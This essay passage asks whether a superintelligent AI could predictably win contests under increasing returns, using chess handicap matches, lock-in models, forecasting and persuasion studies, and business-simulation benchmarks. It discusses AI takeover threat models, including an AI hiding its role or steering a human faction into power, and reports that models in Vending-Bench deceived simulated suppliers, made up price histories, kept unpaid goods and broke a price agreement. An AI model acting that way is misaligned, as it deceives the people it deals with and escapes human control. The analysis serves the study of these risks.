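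Yudkowsky and Nate Soares brought the argument to a wider audience in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In its online supplement, under the question *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, they use the chess engine Stockfish 17 in place of Kasparov. They argue that as an AI gets smarter, its actions become harder to predict, but it becomes easier to predict that it will get what it is aiming for.

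### What a market would have to share with chess

The forecast about Stockfish is based on a huge record of games. Extending it to a market also requires assuming that a contest under increasing returns resembles chess in the ways that let the better player win.

Chess resembles competition under increasing returns in some ways. A player who wins a piece can use it to win more, so leads tend to grow, and a game contains dozens of decisions in which the better player can gain a little. But chess starts level, its rules never change, nothing outside the board interferes, and neither player can recruit allies during the game. Everybody also knows that both players want to win. A company may prefer to sell its business, as Uber did in China, so an outsider who knew it was the cleverest competitor might still not know which result to expect.

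The philosopher Nick Bostrom reached a similar conclusion in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* without relying on chess (the relevant chapter is summarised in Grace 2014, *Superintelligence 7*). He says a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough for complete world domination. Bostrom thinks one AI project could get such a lead if AI improves very fast once it reaches a certain level. Leading projects in the past were typically a few months to a few years ahead of the next, and the effect of such a lead depends on the speed of progress. If an AI's capability doubles every month, a project three months ahead is eight times as capable as its rival. If it doubles every week, the project is about 8,000 times as capable. Bostrom's argument therefore depends on the gap between projects, and a superintelligence with an equally capable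 rival would not have this advantage.

### Chess without a rook

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel, in *Superintelligence faces a no-win scenario*, objects that people judge the value of intelligence from contests in which everything else is equal. He imagines an AI that is 100 times smarter than humans at every kind of problem. He says he could easily beat it at chess, even out of practice, if it had only its king and pawns. In StarCraft, a computer game in which players gather resources and build armies, he thinks starting 30 seconds late would probably make the AI lose consistently to great human players, because thinking faster does not make its game run faster. He then describes a game called Conquer the World, in which a lone agent faces all of humanity, and argues that no strategy can win it consistently.

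Hoel did not test any of this, and his chess handicap is extreme. On the usual scale, where a pawn is worth 1 point, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, the AI would give up 31 of its 39 points. In *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, the blogger titotal tried smaller handicaps against the chess engine Stockfish 14. titotal estimates their own strength at about 1100 on the Elo scale, which measures chess skill, and Stockfish's at about 3550, a gap that would give titotal about one chance in 1.3 million in a normal game. titotal won about 90% of games when Stockfish played without its queen. Stockfish won about half when it played without its two bishops, and lost only one game in about fifty when it played without a rook.

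titotal's method was to exchange pieces whenever possible. At the start of a game without Stockfish's queen, the material is 39 points to 30. If both sides lose all their bishops and knights, it is 27 to 18, which is a larger advantage in proportion and leaves Stockfish with less to set traps with. The weaker player wants a simpler and shorter contest.

Other estimates also suggested that a missing piece would cancel out superhuman skill at chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* estimates that playing without a queen would lower the rating of AlphaZero, an engine from Google's DeepMind, from about 3500 to about 1500, so a grandmaster rated 2500 should beat it easily.

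Later results showed that engines can do much better than this. Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine about as strong as Stockfish, and its developers have built special versions for playing with a handicap. The table shows some of these versions' matches against strong players. Each player gets a few minutes in a blitz game, roughly 10 to 60 minutes in a rapid game and an hour or more in a classical game.

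| Date | Human side | Leela plays without | Speed | Leela's points | Human points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | David Navara | a knight | rapid and blitz | 3 | 7 |
| 2024 | Awonder Liang | a knight | rapid and blitz | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| 2024 | Aleksandr Lenderman | a knight | rapid | 15 | 3 |
| January 2025 | Joel Benjamin | a knight | classical | 3.5 | 4.5 |
| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a knight | blitz | 14 | 2 |
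| 2025 | Hikaru Nakamura | a rook | blitz | 9.5 | 4.5 |
| November 2025 | 17 players in Jerusalem | a rook | classical | 22 | 9 |
| March 2026 | Jeffery Xiong | its queen (Xiong without a knight) | blitz | 14 | 20 |

The Navara, Liang and Benjamin scores come from VnExpress' *Siêu máy chấp mã, thua Đại kiện tướng cờ vua*, and the Lenderman score comes from Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024). *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports Nakamura's matches, including a drawn match that Leela played without a queen at an even faster speed. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster, runs the handicap versions on his own computers, so he has a stake in the project, but anyone can replay the games online.

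### Why the special versions do better

Navara faced the ordinary engine, and the others faced versions the developers had trained for handicap games. An ordinary engine looks for the best move against a perfect opponent. When it starts without a queen, every move loses against such an opponent, so the engine has little basis for choosing the one that would cause a human the most trouble. A reader's comment under *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, a copy of titotal's post, suggests that this explains much of titotal's success. A player there, far stronger than titotal, reports beating Stockfish on the first attempt when it played without a rook, but losing badly to Leela when it played without a queen.

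Leela's handicap versions instead choose moves that work against strong but fallible players. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. A player who chooses at random cannot lose on average, but gains nothing from an opponent who plays rock too often. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler notes that in handicap games, keeping up tension matters much more than finding the best move, and that Leela may have to give up further pawns to maintain it.

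This resembles the contest for three buyers, in which the far-sighted firm gained its advantage by knowing exactly how its short-sighted rival set prices. An agent can partly make up for having fewer resources if it knows what mistakes its opponents will make, but it would have to learn those mistakes first. The Leela project has had plenty of opportunity to do so, since its handicap versions had played more than a million games by December 2025, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). A sponsor can't compete for the same market that many times, so it has less opportunity to learn its rivals' mistakes.

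Time also makes a large difference. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025) reports that Leela, starting without one knight, scored 8.5 out of 9 in blitz against Fabiano Caruana, one of the world's best players. Benjamin was rated far below Caruana, but he had an hour per game plus 30 seconds a move, and he won the match. He won the first two games by closing the position with locked pawns, which leaves an engine fewer chances for tactics. After losing the fifth game, he took draws in positions where he was better to protect his lead.

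Leela Chess Zero estimates that Leela, playing without a rook, performed at a rating of about 2900 against top grandmasters in blitz and about 2300 in the classical games in Jerusalem. But Leela played at blitz speed in Jerusalem too, and Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) explains that it moved almost instantly against Benjamin. The results therefore show how much extra time helps people, not how well an engine would play if it also used that time. A contest between technical standards lasts for years, which gives human competitors time to think, but an AI could think for years too.

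Playing without a queen is still a large handicap. The project estimates that the break-even point in blitz is near international master strength, the title below grandmaster, or very roughly 2400. That is about 900 points higher than the AlphaZero estimate, but a 2500-rated grandmaster would still be a slight favourite. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a contest in which Leela gave up its queen for the opponent's knight. The only titled player to finish ahead was Xiong, one of the world's strongest blitz players.

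These results weaken Hoel's claim that small disadvantages defeat even a very intelligent player, but they support his broader point that some disadvantages are too large for any amount of skill to overcome. People have repeatedly misjudged that limit, even in chess, which they have studied for centuries. Nobody has measured what disadvantage in a market would be equivalent to playing chess without a rook.

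### How a small edge becomes a near-certain win

Elo ratings turn a difference in skill into an expected score, counting a draw as half a win. If one player's rating is D points higher, that player should score

1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

Under the rating formula, a player with a 100-point rating lead has an expected score of 64%, and a 400-point lead raises that to 91%. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 71% against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The formula gives that score for a lead of 155 points, so Leela performed at about 2321.

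A player can have a large lead without being better at everything. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* argues that people still understand some positions better than Stockfish does, but Stockfish's rating is more than 800 points above the human record, which makes it about a 100 to 1 favourite. It gains enough on most moves to make up for some bad ones.

Arthur's random walk shows how such gains add up in a market. Suppose a skilled agent promotes technology A and wins each new buyer with a fixed probability slightly above one half. The formula for unequal camps of buyers gives the agent's chance of winning the market when the two technologies start level.

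| Chance of winning each buyer | Lock-in at a lead of 2 | Lock-in at a lead of 10 | Lock-in at a lead of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 54% | 69% | 92% |
| 55% | 60% | 88% | 99.8% |
| 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.99% |

If the agent wins each buyer 55% of the time, the contest takes 4 buyers on average when lock-in requires a lead of 2, 76 when it requires a lead of 10, and nearly 300 when it requires a lead of 30. The same skill counts for more in a longer contest. Winning 55% of the time corresponds to a 35-point advantage on the Elo scale. If lock-in requires a lead of 10, the agent is as likely to win the market as a player with a 350-point advantage is to win a single game. At a lead of 30, the equivalent advantage is 1,050 points.

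This is why the chess engine's victory is so predictable. Players who beat Leela when it had given up its queen for a knight needed more than 70 moves on average, and Leela could gain from a small mistake on any of them. In Jerusalem, where Leela played without a rook, everyone who beat it scored at least 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy, and some people who scored more than 90% lost. The number of decisions that settle a market varies far more. Some markets depend on a few large adopters, such as Warner in the contest between Blu-ray and HD DVD. If two or three adopters of that size settle a market, even a 60% chance of winning each one leaves the result in serious doubt.

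### Noise, mistakes and a late start

Chess depends only on the players' moves, but in a market some buyers choose for reasons that no competitor can influence. Suppose that the agent wins 60% of the buyers it can influence, and that the market locks in once one side leads by 10 buyers. If the agent can influence every buyer, its chance of winning the market is 98%. If half of all buyers instead choose as if by tossing a coin, the agent wins 55% of buyers overall, and its chance of winning the market falls to 88%. If four buyers in five choose this way, it falls to 69%.

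Even perfect skill does not remove this limit. An agent that wins every buyer it can influence, but can influence only one in ten, also wins 55% overall, so more intelligence helps only if it lets the agent influence more buyers.

These figures also assume that the agent's failures are independent. A wrong belief about what buyers want would lose it many buyers for the same reason, as may have happened to Sony with its one-hour tape. Suppose the agent has an 80% chance of understanding the market and winning 60% of buyers, and a 20% chance of misunderstanding it and winning only 40%. It wins 56% of buyers on average. If its failures were independent, that would give it a 92% chance of winning the market, but here its chance is only 79%. A longer contest doesn't help if the agent keeps making the same mistake, although it may give the agent time to notice.

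Hoel's objection concerns the starting position. The next table keeps lock-in at a lead of 10 but lets the agent start behind.

| Chance of winning each buyer | Level start | 5 behind | 9 behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25% | 5% |
| 52% | 69% | 41% | 10% |
| 55% | 88% | 65% | 19% |
| 60% | 98% | 87% | 33% |

An agent that wins 60% of buyers can recover from a moderate deficit, much as the chess engine Leela can win without a knight. If it starts 9 buyers behind, it will probably lose. If its rival has already locked in the market, these odds no longer apply, and the agent would have to pay buyers to switch or find a way around the network effect.

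### Choosing which contests to enter

Defenders of the chess argument reply that a superior agent would not agree to start without its queen. One of titotal's readers argues that a superintelligence would not let people discover there was a fight until it had made sure of winning. In a market, the agent would have many ways to avoid a bad starting position. It could enter early, when nobody is ahead, or look for a market with many small buyers. If it wins 55% of buyers, moving from a market that locks in at a lead of 2 to one that locks in at a lead of 10 raises its chance of winning from 60% to 88% without any increase in skill.

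The agent could also enter several markets. If it needs to win only one of three, and has a 60% chance in each, it will succeed 94% of the time. But a competitor with no special skill and a 50% chance in each would succeed 88% of the time, so the high success rate comes mostly from having three attempts. An agent that would lose everything after one failure, perhaps because people would shut it down, doesn't have this option.

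Waiting in secret suits a surprise attack better than a contest for adopters. An installed base is hard to hide, and while the agent waits, its rivals may gain the users it will later need. The agent could instead hide its own part in the contest. In a comment on Grace's post, Daniel Kokotajlo suggests that an AI might advise one human faction in a war and end up in charge afterward. He was responding to a discussion of how a few hundred Spaniards conquered the Aztec and Inca empires with the help of many local allies. One of Hoel's readers thinks conflict may not be necessary, because people might hand over more and more decisions to an AI that decides better than they do. The AI would then face no handicap, because the people who might have opposed it would have adopted it.

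Critics answer that an agent can only choose among contests that are still open. Others may already lead in the markets that matter most, and they can join forces against a newcomer. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, argues in a section of Grace's post that new technologies usually spread through the whole world, or at least through a wartime coalition, so large groups overtake small ones. He estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would have to become about 10,000 times more productive to outcompete everybody else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. Grace adds that copies of the most capable AI could belong to many owners, in which case no single agent would have the advantage even if AI did most of the world's work.

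Combining forces works better in a market than in chess. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* includes a bet that AlphaZero would win 100 games before all the world's grandmasters, working together on one move a day, won one. The grandmasters would still have only one set of pieces, whereas companies that combine bring their money, factories and customers with them, as JVC's allies did against Betamax.

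They could also use AI. titotal suggests that people working with a less intelligent but more controllable AI might defeat a much more intelligent one that had escaped their control. Suppose this help reduced the stronger agent's chance of winning each buyer in the random walk from 60% to 52%, and its opponents also started 5 buyers ahead. Together, these changes would reduce its chance of winning the market from 98% to 41%.

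## 2017 to 2026: how far foresight reaches in unstable systems

The comparison with a chess engine assumes that a cleverer player sees further ahead than its opponent. Both players in chess know the exact position, but nobody knows the exact state of a market. In some systems, a tiny error about the present grows until a forecast is useless. If markets with increasing returns behave this way, even a superintelligence might see little further ahead than its rivals.

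### How quickly a forecast goes bad

*How Feasible Is the Rapid Development of Artificial Superintelligence?* (Sotala, 2017) describes and then answers the objection that long forecasts are less accurate because of errors in the data, faults in the model and limited computing time, and that looking further ahead can take exponentially more measurements. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) bases the objection on chaos theory, the study of systems in which uncertainty grows exponentially. The standard example is the weather, where after about ten days the best simulations do worse than a guess based on past weather in the same place.

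Suppose that a small error e in the starting data grows to e × exp(λt) after time t, where λ is the growth rate. The forecast stays useful until the error reaches the largest one that the forecaster can tolerate. That takes

T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error / initial error).

If errors double every month, λ is ln 2, or about 0.69 per month. An analyst who knows a product's market share to within 1 percentage point, and can tolerate an error of 10 points, can forecast 3.3 months ahead. To forecast ten months further, the analyst must start with an error about 1,000 times smaller (2¹⁰ = 1,024). In a market of a million users, that means knowing the number of adopters to within 10 people instead of 10,000.

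Weather forecasting seems to follow this pattern. Heninger and Johnson observe that forecasts have improved linearly, and they guess that this required exponentially more computing power.

A superintelligence could build better models and calculate faster, but to get better data it would need more sensors or more access to records of what people do. Heninger and Johnson argue that some error would always remain, because quantum physics limits how precisely anyone can measure, and chaos can amplify atomic-scale uncertainty until it affects large events. They also think chaos in the brain probably makes some important human behaviour unpredictable, which would make people harder to manipulate.

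### Is a market like the weather?

Chaos still allows some forecasts. Nobody can say whether it will rain in Leeds on a particular day next March, but records show how often it rains there in March. A predictable advantage is also a probability, so an agent may have one even if nobody can forecast the course of the contest. Heninger and Johnson add that in some chaotic systems even the long-run pattern depends on the starting point or changes unpredictably, which makes the probabilities hard to know too.

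Arthur's random walk is unpredictable for a different reason, the uncertain order in which later buyers arrive. A more accurate count of technology A's current lead doesn't reduce that uncertainty. If an observer miscounts the lead by one sale, the forecast stays wrong by about one sale while the lead remains between the barriers. The uncertainty ends at lock-in, whereas the weather never settles.

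Sotala accepts that prediction has limits but sees no reason to think people are close to them. His evidence is that "superforecasters", the most accurate participants in a large forecasting tournament, predicted events 300 days ahead more accurately than the other participants predicted events 100 days ahead. If errors on such questions doubled monthly, predicting 200 days further ahead would have required starting data about 100 times better. But the superforecasters read the news for a few hours a day, and Sotala doubts that they considered vastly more factors than everyone else. So either errors on these questions grow much more slowly, or ordinary forecasters lose most of their accuracy through poor reasoning, and in both cases a better reasoner could still improve on current forecasts.

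An AI could also keep track of more causes at once. Sotala cites research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that people's mental simulations usually involve about three causal factors. One professor used three factors (inflation, unemployment and foreign exchange) to predict fairly accurately how the move to a market economy would affect Poland's economy. His main mistake was to believe the government's claims about how ruthlessly it would close unproductive plants. A computer model can include thousands of factors, but someone still has to think of including the government's caution about closing plants.

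### Steering with small pushes

Readers of Heninger and Johnson's essay argued instead that an agent can influence a system it cannot forecast. One reader suggested calling chaotic systems "steerable systems". If small causes have large effects, somebody who knows the system well enough can move it a long way with a small push. Another pointed out that a good pinball player tries to keep the ball where the next shot is easy to control, rather than predicting the ball's whole path.

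A simple rule shows what steering requires:

x(next) = 2x + push + noise.

Here x is how far the system has moved from where the agent wants it, and it doubles each month if nobody interferes. Suppose product A has fallen x percentage points behind the tipping point. Each month, A's owner can reduce x by up to 4 points through discounts or advertising, and events that nobody controls can move it by up to 1 point either way.

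At worst, the noise adds a full point to A's deficit, so next month's deficit is 2x − 4 + 1, or 2x − 3. That is smaller than x only if x is below 3. In general, A's owner can be sure of pulling the product back only while

distance < owner's largest push − largest noise.

A rival who pushes the other way reduces this limit by the size of their own largest push. The table shows the worst case when A's owner pushes as hard as it can every month.

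| A's position at the start | After 1 month | After 2 months | After 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 behind | 1 behind | 1 ahead | 5 ahead |
| 3 behind | 3 behind | 3 behind | 3 behind |
| 3.5 behind | 4 behind | 5 behind | 7 behind |
| 2 behind, with a rival who can push by 2 | 3 behind | 5 behind | 9 behind |

A's owner never needs to forecast more than a month ahead, because it can predict one month, act, check the result and repeat. This answers a reader who objected that no agent can control more than it can predict. But the owner has to keep checking. If A starts level and nobody attends to it, it could be 1 point behind after one month, 3 after two and 7 after three. An owner whose largest push is 4 must therefore act after one month, because after two A may already be at the limit. Doubling the largest push to 8 allows one more month of inattention, just as halving the initial error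 adds one month of foresight.

For the same reason, acting early takes a smaller push. A push of 1 point today has the same effect as 2 points next month or 1,024 points in ten months. To undo A's push of 4 points, a rival needs about 4.8 points after a week, 8 after a month and 32 after three months.

The reader who proposed the term "steerable systems" said that an agent with precise enough measurements could use arbitrarily weak influence to control a system. In this example, a push of a tenth of a point would be enough if there were no noise and A were less than a tenth of a point behind. With noise of up to 1 point a month, chance can cancel such a push before it grows. Better measurement does not help against future noise, so the agent needs enough force to overcome it.

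Opponents make it harder still. Another reader argued that "active controllers with tighter feedback loops" could counter a much more intelligent agent, and could make themselves harder to predict by basing some decisions on random numbers. In the example, if a rival can push by 3 points, A's owner has no guarantee even from a level start (4 − 1 − 3 = 0), however well the owner understands the market.

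The same reader said that an agent has to keep intervening in a chaotic system, because the system stops following the agent's plan once the agent loses contact with it. A market that locks in needs intervention only until it tips. For example, if a rival can push by 2 points and the noise is at most 1, A stays ahead without further help once it leads by more than 3. Until then, steering the market takes frequent observation, early action and more force than the opponents have.

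### AI in forecasting tournaments

AI has quickly become better at forecasting. When Metaculus (2026), a forecasting platform, launched a new test of AI forecasting in February, people still forecast better than AI. Metaculus projected that AI could overtake its general community of forecasters by April 2026 and its professional forecasters by mid-2027. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI systems had probably matched skilled human forecasters on its own test, ForecastBench, according to Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026).

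On 5 September 2026 an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, as Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports. Hundreds of entrants estimated the chances of events such as new restrictions on data centres, and scored more points the closer their estimates were to the truth and the longer they stayed close. AIs also came second and fifth. Jeffrey Liang, an independent developer in Texas, built the winner in less than 150 hours for a couple of thousand dollars in computing and data. He beat four start-ups that had raised more than $15 million between them.

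The human entrants were not necessarily the world's best, and the questions covered only about four months. Telling the Future, whose author works with one of the start-ups, Preseen, compares the cup to an exhibition match. One of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi, the sixth-best return in its history. Because this result was picked out for being so good, it is weak evidence of what a typical AI forecaster would earn.

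These results show that AI can forecast months ahead about as well as good human forecasters, in a world full of unpredictable events. But a tournament entrant only watches, like Arthur's observer, while an agent that wants to win a market has to predict what its own actions would change.

Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* explains why the two skills differ. Suppose companies usually cut prices when their product is in trouble. A forecaster asked whether A will lose users if its owner cuts the price in March might correctly say yes, because a price cut would be a sign of trouble. But the owner wants to know what effect the cut itself would have. About a year before the article, the Forecasting Research Institute tested AI on "if" questions and found it significantly worse at them than at ordinary ones. Experts there expect steady improvement but think AI is still behind the best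 human forecasters.

The institute is now using Freeciv, a strategy game about building civilisations, to test forecasts of cause and effect. Researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, which they cannot do with a real market. Long-range forecasts are also largely untested, because checking them takes decades. Both human and AI forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress in AI, which suggests that a contest between new technologies would also be hard to forecast.

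The best forecasters may not keep their advantage for long, either. According to Hindustan Times, a forecast from human superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while the start-up FutureSearch charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. The Straits Times' *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* reports that hedge funds are usually the quickest to buy such forecasts, and that another start-up, Mantic, has worked for a large American company and the British government. If every competitor can buy about the same forecast, none of them gains an advantage from it. Liang's victory suggests that a small budget is enough to catch up.

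### Persuading people in conversation

Forecasting alone doesn't influence people, but AI has also become good at changing their minds. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 written conversations. In three of the four experiments, people rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it for about 14 minutes with a person or an AI, without being told which, and then rated it again.

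The strongest human group was 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, had paid time to prepare and could win up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points on average, compared with a control group that chatted about something neutral, and AI moved opinions 4.6 points further. Later, 43 of the debaters spent eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. AI still beat them by 4.1 points.

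The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in less than a second, while debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. Its lead over the coached group of human persuaders fell to zero only when the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the number of claims closely predicted how far opinions moved, and inaccurate claims seemed to persuade people about as well as accurate ones.

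In the fourth experiment, AI competed with professional fundraisers to persuade people to give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, the fundraisers raised donations by 6.6 pence per person and AI by 21.3 pence.

This is good evidence that AI can be more persuasive than skilled people in written conversation, but it isn't evidence of strategic foresight. The AI followed an instruction to give people information, and its advantage seems to come from how much it could write in the time available. No one argued for the other side, and much of the advantage might disappear if two rival sponsors used the same AI on the same buyers. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that power could then pass to the companies that supply the AI, since they can decide which positions it argues for.

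The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, up to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after about four and a half months.

Here the push faded, rather than doubling every month as it does in the steering example. A sponsor could still get a lasting result if people adopted its product before the effect wore off. If they only came to like it, the sponsor would probably have to persuade them again.

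### Running a business for a simulated year

Researchers also test AI by giving it a company to run. *AutoVend* (2026) distinguishes these tests from tasks with a fixed goal because costs keep accruing and the market keeps changing even when the AI does nothing. Most of the simulations the paper describes cover a single shop or vending machine.

The best known is *Vending-Bench 2*, from the AI testing company Andon Labs. A model starts with $500 and a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible in a simulated year. GPT-6 Astra, a model from OpenAI, leads with an average of about $15,500, according to Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location. Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives average final balances for three models that played both versions in September:

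| Model | Alone | Against the other two |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | $14,428 | $10,530 |
| Grok 4.7 | $10,537 | $7,930 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $9,235 | $8,094 |

GPT-6 Sol did best on its own and then won three of the four Arena games, so someone who had seen the solo results could have picked the Arena favourite. But with only four games, a model named beforehand would have won at least three about one time in nine even if all three models had been equally good. All three earned less when they had competitors.

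Some of the money may come from faults in the simulation. Another language model plays the suppliers, and all three models deceived them. For example, Opus 5.5 made up price histories, and GPT-6 Sol kept goods it had not paid for. A real supplier would probably stop delivering to a customer who did not pay. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that suppliers played by a language model also make each run partly random, and uses fixed rules to decide prices and deals instead.

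In an earlier Arena, the models tried to agree on prices by email. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it. The model may have planned to mislead its rivals or failed to stick to its plan, and we can't tell which from the sales figures alone. The Arena also has no obvious network effect, because a can of cola is worth no more to a buyer when other people use the same machine.

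*CEO-Bench* (Chen, Narasimhan and Liu, 2026) is a harder test that includes some increasing returns. A model runs a software company for 500 simulated days, starting with $1 million and no customers. Existing customers help attract new ones, and satisfied customers improve the company's reputation. The model cannot see what customers want or will pay, so it must infer both from sales, cancellations and complaints. Research and advertising cost money immediately and may pay off weeks later.

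Sixteen models each played three times, and only three models ever finished with more than they started with. The last row of the table shows a simple program that keeps prices fixed, concentrates on a few customer groups and adjusts its computing capacity to recent use.

| Player | Cash at the end of the best run | Runs that ended in bankruptcy |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | $12.6 million | 1 of 3 |
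| GPT-5.6 Sol | $11.3 million | 2 of 3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | $2.4 million | 1 of 3 |
| Simple program | $15.8 million | not reported |

The comparison with the simple program is not quite fair to the models. Chen and colleagues tried many settings for the program in the same simulation and reported the best, whereas the models had to learn the market while running the company. The test also left out GPT-6 Astra. But the best model went bankrupt a third of the time, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly certain victory, even against a fairly simple opponent.

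That opponent is a competitor that makes customers more demanding over time. Part of its response undoes 20% to 50% of the quality the company has added, much like the rival's push in the steering example. Removing the competitor made the game much easier for the one model tested this way. But the competitor follows a formula and never plans ahead, so the test measures how well a model copes with pressure, not whether it can outwit another planner.

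Each week, the models also had to forecast how much cash they would have four weeks later. Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 made much smaller forecasting errors early in the game than three weaker models, and they wrote more plans of the form "if this happens, do that". This is some evidence that short-range forecasts and prepared responses help an agent steer, although a generally better model would probably be better at both anyway. In a version lasting only 50 days, every model tested lost money, so distant consequences were not the only difficulty.

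A model can also score highly without holding a market. The goal was to finish with as much cash as possible, and in their best runs both GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 let their customer numbers fall to zero well before the end. A sponsor hoping for lock-in would need to keep its customers.

Andon Labs has also let AI models start real businesses of their own choosing. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists a same-day printer of funeral programmes that had made two sales and lost $503, and a translation service that had made one sale and lost $104. Eight of the listed businesses had together made 11 sales and lost $1,142. New businesses often lose money at first, and these had spent very little, so their results are better evidence of how hard it is to find a first customer than of how well an AI could exploit a lead.
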